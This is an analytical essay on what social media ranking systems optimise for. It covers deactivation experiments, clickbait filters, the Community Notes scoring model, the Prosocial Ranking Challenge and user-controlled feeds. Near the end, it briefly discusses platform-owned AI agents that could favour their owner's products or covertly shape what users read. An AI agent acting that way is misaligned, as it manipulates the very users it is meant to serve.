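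Feeds do better on reversibility. When Clegg published his essay, Facebook also began letting users override its ranking and see the newest posts first. An easy switch makes staying with the ranked feed look more like a choice, but only if users can find it. In *Anthony and the algorithm* (2026), the economist John Quiggin gives qualified support to an Australian proposal to make platforms let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. He expects many people to opt out if it is easy, as he has done on Substack, Bluesky and Mastodon, but admits that this is intuition. He also thinks platforms will probably make opting out difficult, and would prefer an opt-in rule, under which the ranked feed stays off until the user asks for it. Using a ranked feed under that rule would be much better evidence of consent, because the user would have had to act to get it.

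Users have many other apps to choose from, and people use several at once, but neither a rival app nor a deleted account replaces the friends who stay behind. The argument that users are free to leave therefore depends on how much they lose by leaving without their friends.

### The price of quitting alone and together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, estimated that loss in money. In the summer of 2023 they recruited American college students online and offered to pay them to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, along with some students who used neither or only one.

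The researchers measured how much users would need to be paid to quit alone by asking each one whether they would deactivate for various sums while everyone else stayed on. They told participants that a computer would draw an offer at random. Someone whose minimum was below the offer could receive the full offer, and someone who held out for more got nothing. Overstating the minimum could therefore lose a participant an offer worth taking but could never raise the payment, so participants did best by answering honestly.

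They then described a large-scale study at the student's university. In one version, the researchers would offer all the other participants money to deactivate, and each user again named a price for deactivating too. In the other version, one randomly chosen student would decide whether all participants, including themselves, should deactivate. The researchers would pay the others just enough to compensate them. The chooser could ask for money to accept the group's deactivation, or give up money to make it happen.

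| Average over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted once others had also been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The same people who wanted $55 to leave TikTok while others stayed would, on average, have paid $24 for everyone on campus, themselves included, to leave. The two prices are consistent because they compare using TikTok with different things. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a user, using TikTok when everyone else does is worth −$24, and being the only one left out is worth $55 less than that, or −$79. Using TikTok is therefore worse than a campus without it but much better than being left out, so a sensible person uses it while wishing that nobody did. Bursztyn and colleagues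 call this a product market trap.

Sunstein compares it to a party. You may go because your friends are going and your absence would send the wrong signal, yet still be delighted if the host cancelled. Your attendance shows that you would rather go than miss a party that is happening, but not that you are glad it is happening.

Among users who would rather live in a world without the platform, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. The platforms also bothered students who did not use them, and 83% of those without TikTok would have paid for others to quit it. As a check, the researchers ran the experiment with map apps, which people can use whether or not their friends do. Map users put a positive value on everyone keeping the apps, so the students weren't simply hostile to technology or confused by the questions.

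### How far to trust the prices

The sample is the most obvious weakness. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and people who like a platform less are probably more willing to leave it. The researchers could check this for Instagram, where 39% of the users who refused preferred a world without the platform, against 57% of those who agreed. The difference is substantial, but 39% is still a lot of users to wish the platform did not exist. Older adults may well also feel less pressure to keep up than students do.

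The mass deactivation was also hypothetical in practice, and it never happened anywhere. It was to go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and the company supplying participants had signed up an average of 7% of undergraduates at the colleges involved. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of it going ahead at about 45%. The researchers concede that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". In their defence, they report that students who thought the deactivation more likely did not value the platform more highly. But each student had only a small chance of being the one whose choice counted, so they had little financial reason to think hard about their answer.

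The scales also differed. Users could offer up to $200 for everyone to quit, but they could not offer money to quit alone, since anyone can do that for free. To test whether this difference explained the result, the researchers assumed that everybody who wanted no payment to quit alone would have paid about $210 to do so. The average payment users wanted for quitting alone fell, but it was still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

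The finding is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Most Instagram users would not have paid for everyone to quit, and the median user valued keeping it at $10, so a minority with strong feelings produced the negative average. The survey answers point the other way, with 57% of Instagram users but only 33% of TikTok users preferring a world without the platform. The survey asked about the whole world and the payment question only about the campus, but a gap that large suggests that many students had no settled view. The exact dollar amounts are less certain than the general result that many people would pay to remove a platform they would want money to give up themselves.

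The experiment also priced whole platforms, not their ranking formulas, so a student who wishes TikTok did not exist may dislike its ranking, the time it takes, or what classmates post there. But if people can use a platform every day and still wish it did not exist, their daily use cannot show that they endorse its objective.

A measure that most TikTok users in the sample would pay for is also less open to the charge of paternalism, because it does not override their wishes, though it would override those of the other 40%. Partly for this reason, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, doubt that broad restrictions on adults make sense. They would rather regulators look at features that make it worse to stay off a platform, such as TikTok hiding comments from people without an account. A company can gain users this way without improving its product.

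They also favour groups agreeing to take breaks together, and some of them have founded a company, Nomo, to organise this. Their experiment suggests that such agreements will be hard to keep. After others had been asked to quit TikTok, the average user still wanted $39 to do the same.

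## The proposal to give platforms better objectives

If many people will go on using platforms they wish did not exist, it matters what those platforms optimise for. In *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?*, Edwin Chen describes the results of objectives he worked on as an engineer. Optimising for watch time at YouTube led to videos that were longer for the sake of being longer. Optimising for engagement at Facebook made the restaurant chain Hooters the top result for people searching for restaurants in Houston. At Twitter, counting favourites and replies put toxic posts at the top of the feed. The metrics rose in every case. Chen still wanted companies to use a metric, but one that was closer to human values and also quick and easy to measure.

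Many engineers accept that platforms have had the wrong objective and think the remedy is to optimise for a better one. Companies already try to do this. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Jonathan Stray, now at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and his co-authors collected cases in which companies had changed recommender systems for the sake of diversity, fairness, well-being or accuracy. The companies usually had people label examples, trained a classifier to imitate the labels, and used its output to adjust the ranking. Stray and his co-authors call this values engineering.

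### A filter for clickbait

Values engineering has three steps: identify a value, turn it into something a computer can measure, and adjust the ranking. Facebook went through all three in its campaign against clickbait.

Headlines that hid the point of a story drew many clicks, so Facebook's feed promoted them. But *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) reported that when Facebook surveyed people, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read an article before clicking. Facebook chose to follow the survey rather than the clicks.

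The feed's first measure of clickbait still relied on behaviour. It used how long people stayed away after clicking a link, and whether they then liked, commented on or shared the story. Both signals are rough. Someone who opens a train timetable, finds the right train and returns ten seconds later looks the same as someone who felt cheated.

The change helped, but publishers kept writing clickbait. Two years later, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) described a filter built from labelled examples. Facebook staff categorised tens of thousands of headlines according to whether each one withheld information needed to understand the article and whether it exaggerated the story. For example, a headline might leave out the name of the person who tripped on the red carpet, or exaggerate by announcing that apples are bad for you. Staff checked each other's labels.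 Software then picked out phrases that were common in the clickbait headlines but not in the others, much as a spam filter does.

Facebook lowered the ranking of links from pages and websites that consistently posted clickbait headlines, and lifted the penalty if they stopped. Some weighted scores subtract the probability that a post is clickbait, and a filter like this can also provide that probability.

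Users had told Facebook what they disliked, but its staff wrote the two tests, applied the labels and set the penalty. *What are you optimizing for?* criticises companies' general practice on similar grounds, saying that they deal with problems one at a time and have seldom involved users or anyone else affected.

### Managing by well-being

Stray (2020) makes a broader proposal in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*. He thinks companies should borrow the measures that governments and researchers have spent decades developing to assess whether people's lives are going well. In the best-known one, people rate their satisfaction with life as a whole from 0 to 10. These ratings are about equally reliable across cultures and correlate with how people make major decisions. The OECD's Better Life Index adds statistics such as air pollution, housing costs and voter turnout.

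Under Stray's proposal, a company would first decide which community it was trying to benefit, then choose a measure of well-being with that community's help and judge the product team by it. The team could write the measure into the ranking formula or use it to test other changes. The company would check what happened to people and publish the results. Judging the team matters as much as changing the formula, because managers who are responsible for well-being might replace the ranked feed with a chronological one, which no adjustment of the formula's weights would lead them to do.

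Life satisfaction is hard to use in this way because it depends on so much besides a feed. IEEE 7010, an engineering standard that compiles hundreds of well-being measures, suggests comparing users with non-users before and after a change. Suppose that users' average satisfaction rises from 7.0 to 7.1 while non-users' rises from 7.0 to 7.2. The change then seems to have left users' satisfaction 0.1 points lower than it would otherwise have been, even though it rose. Stray knew of no published example of a company making this comparison. The comparison also assumes that the change doesn't affect non-users, which critics of social media deny.

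The team would still need a fast proxy to rank individual posts, and Goodhart's law would apply to that proxy too. Stray answers that people must keep checking the proxy and replace it when it fails. He adds that a fall in measured polarisation can mislead, since it may only mean that minority voices have gone quiet.

### How Community Notes scores agreement

Bridging-based ranking avoids some of these difficulties by using people's judgements of particular items. Its best-documented use is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

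A simple vote could not do this, because the larger camp would win every time. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the programme's original name, set out the alternative. Their model predicts the rating r that contributor u will give note n:

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of contributors to rate notes as helpful.
- iᵤ is the leniency of this contributor, which is high for someone who approves of nearly everything.
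- fᵤ is the contributor's viewpoint and fₙ is the viewpoint the note appeals to. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- iₙ is the note's intercept. *Understanding Birdwatch* defines it as the note's helpfulness beyond what raters' viewpoints and leniency can explain.

The program infers viewpoints from the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once. It penalises large intercepts more heavily than large viewpoint numbers, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint wherever it can.

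In an invented example, 100 equally lenient contributors rate two notes, giving 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. Eighty are in a blue camp, with a viewpoint of +1, and twenty are in a green camp, with a viewpoint of −1. The general tendency μ is 0.2, and the example leaves out the penalty.

| | Blue approvals (of 80) | Green approvals (of 20) | Total | fₙ | Intercept iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
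| First note | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second note | 56 | 14 | 70 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the first note, the model has to predict 1 for blue contributors and 0 for green ones. That gives two equations, 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0, so the intercept is 0.3. For the second note, 70% of each camp approved, so viewpoint makes no difference and the intercept is 0.5. If a note needs an intercept of 0.4 to appear, only the second note appears, although it received ten fewer approving votes. Another 800 blue contributors could approve of the first note without raising its intercept.

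The intercept measures agreement across the main divide among contributors, not truth, so an accurate note stays hidden if one camp refuses to accept it, and a mistaken note can pass if both camps share the mistake.

### How many notes readers see

Few notes pass the test. X displayed 10.0% of the 437,396 notes that contributors wrote between November 2022 and July 2024, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). As more ratings came in, 30.2% of the displayed notes disappeared, so about 7% of all notes stayed up. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, and suggests that contributors may give up if most of their notes never appear.

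The rate also varies by language. Among the fifteen languages with more than 1,000 notes, *Community Notes* (2025) reports that the share of helpful notes ranges from 5.83% in Polish to 24.26% in Serbian. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no helpful notes.

A low display rate may be acceptable, since many notes may be wrong or unneeded and a strict test keeps partisan ones out. Notes that pass and then disappear are more worrying. Some probably deserved to, but Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes tow center speaks to contributors* describes a more troubling case. A note corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, and contributors rated it helpful within about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful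 status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

The model shows how such a campaign could succeed. In the invented example, if ten of the second note's fourteen green supporters changed their ratings, the note's intercept would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the note would disappear. Bridging gives a small camp as much weight as a large one, which protects the small camp from being outvoted and also makes each of its members more powerful.

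Notes can also arrive too late. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) compares notes written by people, by AI and by both together. It reports that how much a note can slow the spread of a misleading post depends strongly on how soon contributors reach a verdict. AI can supply more notes, and sooner, but people who usually disagree still have to approve them.

Other platforms have copied the idea. On Meta's *Community Notes*, people who have disagreed about earlier notes must agree that a new one is helpful before it appears. X publishes its algorithm and ratings, but Meta and TikTok do not publish comparable data on their contributors, according to a comment submitted in December 2025 to Meta's Oversight Board (2025), which reviews the company's moderation decisions. Outsiders therefore know much more about how well the method works on X than on other platforms.

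### Five rankers on three platforms

Community Notes applies bridging to notes beneath posts and does not change the order of the feed. To test better objectives for whole feeds, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms and offered $60,000 in prizes. Judges picked eight finalists from 21 entries. Testing cost about $50,000 per ranker. The organisers tested three rankers from the competition and two that they chose themselves, partly with money from Jigsaw, a unit of Google.

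*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers did not need the platforms' cooperation, because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items in their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers' server then reordered, removed or added items before the feed appeared. Each participant was randomly given one of the five rankers or left with the platform's own. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey.

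The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The index used to measure it combined ratings of each party on a 100-point scale with questions about being friends with the other side's supporters. The last column gives the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary.

| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarisation index |
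|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, but not significantly |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Lower, but not significantly |
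| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged valuable to both Republicans and Democrats | Lower, but not significantly |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. This is a small change, but the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so it equals two and a half years of growth. One-off efforts such as quizzes and conversations narrow the gap by 5.4 points on average, but Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* points out that their effects wear off, whereas a platform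 can run a new ranker indefinitely.

The evidence is decent but not conclusive. The researchers had named ten outcomes in advance. If the rankers did nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. Three were, and all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The participants leaned Democratic (62%), and the final survey drew only 3,739 responses, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed from those who stayed. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy or support for political violence, and even the news ranker did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

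Stray and colleagues expect the effects to be larger if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, because the extension could not change feeds on phones and gave politicians and journalists no reason to write differently. This seems plausible, but people who wrote for the new ranker would also learn to imitate whatever its classifier counted as compassion. In a lecture at Duke University, Ceren Budak, one of the researchers, named the reliance on toxicity scores among the project's difficulties (Budak, 2026).

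The finding of most interest to companies is that the new rankers cut active use of Facebook by about 22 seconds a day on average and of Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased use of X by 19 seconds. If X's own ranking had been the best possible at holding attention, changing it should have reduced use. It seems that X could have made its users slightly less polarised while also slightly increasing the time they spent on the platform.

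### Who picks the better objective

Companies would still be choosing even the best of these rankers for their users. *A Right to Constructive Optimization* notes that what counts as the right content depends on the goals a platform has chosen. This is as true of bridging as of clicks. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* warns that metrics can create an "illusion of objectivity" and put political decisions beyond the reach of democratic processes. A "civic health" score is harder to dispute than an executive's opinion, even if the executive chose how to calculate it.

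Engineers reply that somebody has to choose, because most users won't. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* reports that people who ran recommender systems told a 2020 workshop that only 1% or 2% of their users ever adjusted a control. Even if ten times as many did, most people would keep the default, so the default should optimise for something better than engagement. Like the cafeteria argument, this doesn't settle who should set the default.

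Stray adds that user control is essential but that even perfect control would not be enough, because choices that suit each person can add up to a bad result for all of them. For example, someone may enjoy a feed full of angry posts while their neighbours put up with the local politics it encourages. He compares the need for collective decisions about algorithms to the need for government. His critics can also use this comparison, because governments, unlike platforms, answer to voters.

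In his essay for Partnership on AI, Stray replies that large-scale optimisation is already happening. He concedes that companies will make mistakes if they try to optimise for happiness, but says that "doing nothing is also a mistake". That is a good reason for a company to replace a formula it knows to be harmful without waiting for a vote, but a weaker reason for it to keep deciding alone afterwards.

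Using established measures also limits a company's discretion, because it can't rewrite the OECD's questions to make its product look better. However, it can still choose among hundreds of them. Community Notes limits X's discretion by letting contributors' ratings determine which notes appear, although X wrote the scoring rule and sets the threshold.

The most direct approach is to let the people affected help build the objective. Stray's example is WeBuildAI, a project with a charity that delivers donated food. Researchers worked with donors' representatives, drivers and local food charities to model how each weighed factors such as driving time and neighbourhood poverty, and the models then voted on where each donation should go. For social media, *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* suggests showing people pairs of posts and asking which should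 rank higher. Someone would still have to decide which quality people should judge the posts on.

### When good aims conflict

Objectives that everyone approves of can still conflict. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) compiles the values that matter for such systems and discusses one in detail, political diversity in a news recommender. Stray cites evidence that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarised, so a news service that wants both diversity and tolerance may have to accept less of one.

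Evidence can sometimes settle which ranker to choose. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the Add News ranker worsened people's reported experience of the platforms by 0.068 standard deviations. The ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation by almost as much as Add News did, without significantly worsening reported experience. Anyone who cares about both outcomes has reason to prefer it, however they weigh them, though the experiment was too small to show whether the two rankers' effects on polarisation differed.

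If Add News were the only option, a company would need to decide how much it values reducing polarisation relative to improving users' experience. Let a be the value of reducing polarisation by one standard deviation and b the value of improving users' experience by one standard deviation. The ranker is worth having if 0.044a is greater than 0.068b, so a must be more than about 1.5 times b. The 0.044 and 0.068 come from the experiment, but a and b are matters of judgement, like the weight on a reply.

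A platform's objective can also burden its users for the benefit of other people. Stray imagines an online shop that ranks products partly by carbon footprint. Shoppers might pay more or search longer, while the benefits would go mostly to people who never visit the shop, so asking its customers would not settle how much the footprint should count.

Reducing polarisation is a contested aim. Stray and colleagues accept that conflict is a normal part of democracy and want to make it constructive rather than remove it. Some scholars they cite find little evidence that disliking the other party leads people to support violence or abandon democratic norms. One of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarisation did so partly by moving moral outrage down the feed. People who have suffered a real injustice often express outrage, and the ranker would lower their posts too unless somebody trained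 it to recognise justified outrage.

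## The proposal to let users set the ranking

Many critics of engagement-based ranking would rather let users choose what their feeds optimise for than have companies improve the objective on their behalf. A single ranking formula can't satisfy both a reader who is sick of outrage and one who wants to know what people are angry about. If each could set the ranking of their own feed, both could have the feed they want.

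Letting users set the ranking directly addresses the complaint about imposition, because they have a say in the formula and can drop one they dislike without losing touch with their friends. It also avoids the charge of paternalism. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, add that users know things their behaviour doesn't show. They distinguish revealed preferences from considered preferences, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. A system that learns from clicks will keep supplying arguments to someone who regrets arguing with strangers every evening, but a user who sets the ranking can ask for fewer.

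### Four ways to hand over the ranking

The most familiar way to give users control over ranking is a setting inside the platform, such as a "not interested" button, a list of muted words or a switch to a chronological feed. European law requires the largest platforms to offer an option that does not rely on profiling. Most tools people have today remove harmful content, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). Muting a word takes some posts out of the feed, but the same formula ranks the rest.

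Middleware is third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's content for the user. The platform would still store posts and accounts, and users would choose among competing rankers. Lazar and colleagues credit the idea to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who argued for it in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021). *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists what supporters hope for: a civil rights organisation could offer a feed with racial justice in mind, a newspaper could add fact checks, and governments would find it harder to suppress speech by pressuring a few companies.

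Middleware has made little progress on the big platforms. A typical ranker needs records of what people click and watch, and platforms refuse to share them, citing competition and data protection law. The data protection concern has merit, since every additional company that receives the records could leak them.

Bluesky has come closest to the idea. Since 2023 it has let anyone publish a custom feed for other people to follow. Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them, along with two developers of feed-building tools. Most feeds gather posts containing certain keywords or hashtags. Only three of the 24 creators had the skills to work without ready-made tools, and nearly all do it as an unpaid hobby. The owner of one of the largest news feeds made $2,000 to $3,000 from advertising in a year. Newer tools may make the work easier. *Bonsai*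 (2025) describes a tool that builds a feed from a written statement of the feed's purpose, and *PILOT* (2025) describes one that records how the user's rules treated every candidate post.

The creator of a custom feed still has some authority over what its followers see. One creator, who runs a feed for academics, expected complaints about posts on the bombing of hospitals but kept the posts because they seemed medically relevant. But a follower who disagrees can switch to another feed without losing any connections, so a creator's choices impose far less on users than a platform-wide formula does. Zhou and colleagues also report that a personalised "For You" feed recently became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky, so at least some users seem not to object to personalised ranking itself.

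The fourth way is to delegate the choice to an agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Lazar and colleagues imagine one that runs on a large language model, takes instructions in ordinary words, and collects posts from X, Bluesky, LinkedIn, mailing lists and blogs into a single feed. It would judge a post by reading it, so it would not need behavioural records from millions of people. Users could ask why a post appeared and correct the answer. If the agent also kept track of their friends across several networks, users could leave one network without losing touch with them.

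### Ranking by a user's own values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets people rank their X feeds by the values they consider important. The system uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides.

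A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post and scores it from 0 to 6 on every value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1 with a slider, and the score of the post is

S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each v is the model's score and each w is the user's weight. Posts with equal scores stay in X's order. In an invented example, a user sets caring to 1, tolerance to 0.5 and wealth to −1, and leaves everything else at 0.

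| Post | Caring | Tolerance | Wealth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal for volunteer drivers at a hospital | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Charity auction of a luxury car | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Tips for getting rich from property | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |

The scale has no negative numbers, so a post mocking charity gets 0 for caring, the same as a weather forecast. Someone who asks for more caring will see more kind posts near the top, but the formula does not treat cruel posts as worse than neutral ones.

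The model's scores are about as good as a person's. On 4,562 posts that several people had labelled, its scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, while individual labellers' scores differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of unlabelled feeds made from their own "For You" posts. X had ranked one feed, and the system had ranked the other by a single value the participant held strongly. Participants correctly identified which feed contained more of that value 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 90% of the time for caring, but did no better than chance for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others.

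In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to pick out the feed they had designed. Those who had moved more than one slider were less likely to succeed (62%) than those who had moved only one (73%).

Among the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders, the new feed order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). X's ranking had been strongest on pleasure and novelty. The participants' settings raised values such as caring, equality and nature about three and a half times as much as values such as achievement, power and wealth.

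Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. That goes a little far, because a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero with X's order. The experiments show that the sliders work, but the researchers did not ask people which feed they preferred, and nobody used the new feed for more than one session. People who ask for humility in a half-hour session may not want it for longer.

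The researchers also chose the list of values and the model that scores them, and they warn that such models may favour Western values. *Alexandria* (2025) describes another browser extension for re-ranking X, which offers a broader library of values. This gives users more choice, though someone still has to decide which values to include.

### Turning a request into a ranking

Sliders cannot express a wish such as "respectful posts from people I disagree with". Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type the request and add it to the ordinary ranking formula:

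score = base score + w × match with the request

The base score is the usual weighted sum of predicted actions. The match is an estimate of how satisfied this user would be with the item, given what they asked for, and w determines how much the request counts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the platform, or perhaps the user, could set w. This choice matters because if a platform set w close to zero, what the user typed would barely affect the ranking.

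A language model could estimate the match by reading every item, but that is hopelessly slow when there are billions of them. CTRL-Rec does most of the work in advance, and the researchers tested it on films:

1. A language model wrote many kinds of request that users of MovieLens, a database of film ratings, might plausibly make.
2. A second model scored how well particular films met those requests, which produced 220,000 examples.
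3. The researchers trained two smaller models to imitate these scores. One turns a request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a film. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the estimated match.

Suppose a request becomes (0.9, 0.1), one film is (0.8, 0.2) and another is (0.1, 0.9). The first film scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the second 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Real lists are much longer, but the arithmetic still takes little computation. The system can store the films' numbers beforehand, so a new request needs only one run of a model. The method is fast enough to influence which items the recommender gathers, whereas a browser extension that re-ranks a feed can only reorder what the platform has already picked. The results are imperfect. A request for "movies with a green ogre" returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji*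 and *Hook*.

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried the system. Each spent eight minutes using genre and decade filters to look for films, and eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests.

| | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
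| Effort (out of 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and interest could easily be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. So people gained control without doing noticeably more work, and the system was no worse at interesting them.

However, the participants were film enthusiasts with a task to complete, which is very different from browsing a social feed. The researchers also set w at 0.995. If the base score received the remaining 0.005, as in an ordinary weighted average, participants' past ratings can have done little more than break ties. The study would then provide little evidence about how to balance what people ask for against what they do, which is the harder problem on a social feed.

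### How many people would use the controls

People in the industry say that 1% or 2% of users ever adjust a control, and the figures from Bluesky are no more encouraging. Zhou and colleagues found that 41,955 people had made a feed, among some 33 million accounts, or about one in 800. Following a feed is much easier than making one, but all the feeds together had 1.3 million likes. Even if every like came from a different account, only 4% of accounts had liked a feed. Likes understate use, however. One creator said that a feed had to serve a million people at once during major events, but no feed in the data had more than about 51,000 likes.

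People also leave settings alone when money is at stake. Gamba and colleagues cite research on robo-advisers, which invest clients' savings automatically. Clients who had previously held only shares kept a default that put half their money in shares, and first-time investors were the least likely to change it.

Low use doesn't necessarily mean that users are content. Carroll and colleagues point to evidence that existing controls often have little effect, and people stop using controls that don't work. Users may also forget to use them. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this with 15 people who used YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, for ten days. One group could state preferences and update them at any time. The other received small prompts while scrolling. For example, someone who had watched several gaming clips and then disliked one might see a suggestion to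 avoid gaming.

The prompted group refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, compared with 0.14 in the other group, which is what a single change among seven people would give. Participants wanted to see 49% of the videos in the prompted group's feeds, compared with 20% in the other group's. The study is very small, but the large difference between the groups suggests that forgetting explains much of the low use.

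Prompts also give the developer renewed influence, because the developer has to decide when to interrupt and which preference to suggest. Lazar and colleagues admit that there is "no easy solution" to the burden on users, beyond designing the software well. Their proposal can still reduce imposition on people who never touch a control, provided they know the control exists and could use it easily, but the default would continue to determine what most of them see.

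### What personal control does for other people

Letting users set their own ranking does not answer Stray's objection that choices which suit each person can add up to a bad result for everyone. For example, a person who is the subject of a rumour cannot use their own settings to keep the rumour out of their neighbours' feeds.

One person's behaviour also affects what the system recommends to similar users. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of such platforms, 32 of whom said they had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Doing so can help other users. In the paper's mathematical model, a system with limited data may never learn what a minority likes and will show them popular items instead. Members of the majority can correct this by engaging with the minority's favourites. Compass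 steers YouTube partly by simulating viewing behaviour, so its users' wishes may well affect what YouTube recommends to people who never installed it.

Defenders reply that personal control can come with limits. Lazar and colleagues would let agents take account of risks to society as well as their users' wishes. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest using democratic methods to cap how far anyone can turn a value up or down, perhaps by keeping each feed within a certain range of the whole population's. But a limit protects other people only if users cannot remove it, and it then imposes an objective on users again, even if a justified one. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) accepts the need for some collective choice and proposes feeds that communities design together and a daily ballot on temporary priorities such as boosting local news.

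Personal control could also narrow what people see. In the slider experiment, 94% of participants chose weights that correlated positively with the values they already held, though the average correlation was a moderate 0.39, and a feed full of caring posts could still contain many political views. Barua and colleagues found that the prompted feeds were about as diverse as the others, and Letterboxd users saw fewer films they already knew. None of these studies lasted long enough to establish whether personal control narrows what people see.

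Lazar and colleagues think critics exaggerate the danger of filter bubbles, because people can already shut themselves in one and most don't. But doing so today takes some effort, and an agent that follows users' instructions would remove that effort. It would also make it just as easy to ask for variety, so the effect would depend largely on what people ask for.

### Whether agents would free users or lock them in

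An agent can represent its user only if nobody else controls it. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) warns, "A more capable model is not a more benevolent model." Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media to supply the first successful agents. An agent owned by such a company could favour that company's products or quietly shape what a user reads. It would also be hard to leave, because after several years it would know its user's tastes, habits and friends, and a rival would have to start from nothing.

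This complicates the proposal, because an agent needs to know its user well to serve their considered preferences. Lazar, who helped write both papers, wants users to control agents that run on their own devices or in a private cloud. Under the 2024 proposal, agents would also keep a plain-language description of the user's preferences, which the user could read and edit. That description should be easier to take to a rival than years of behavioural data, if the company lets the user export it.

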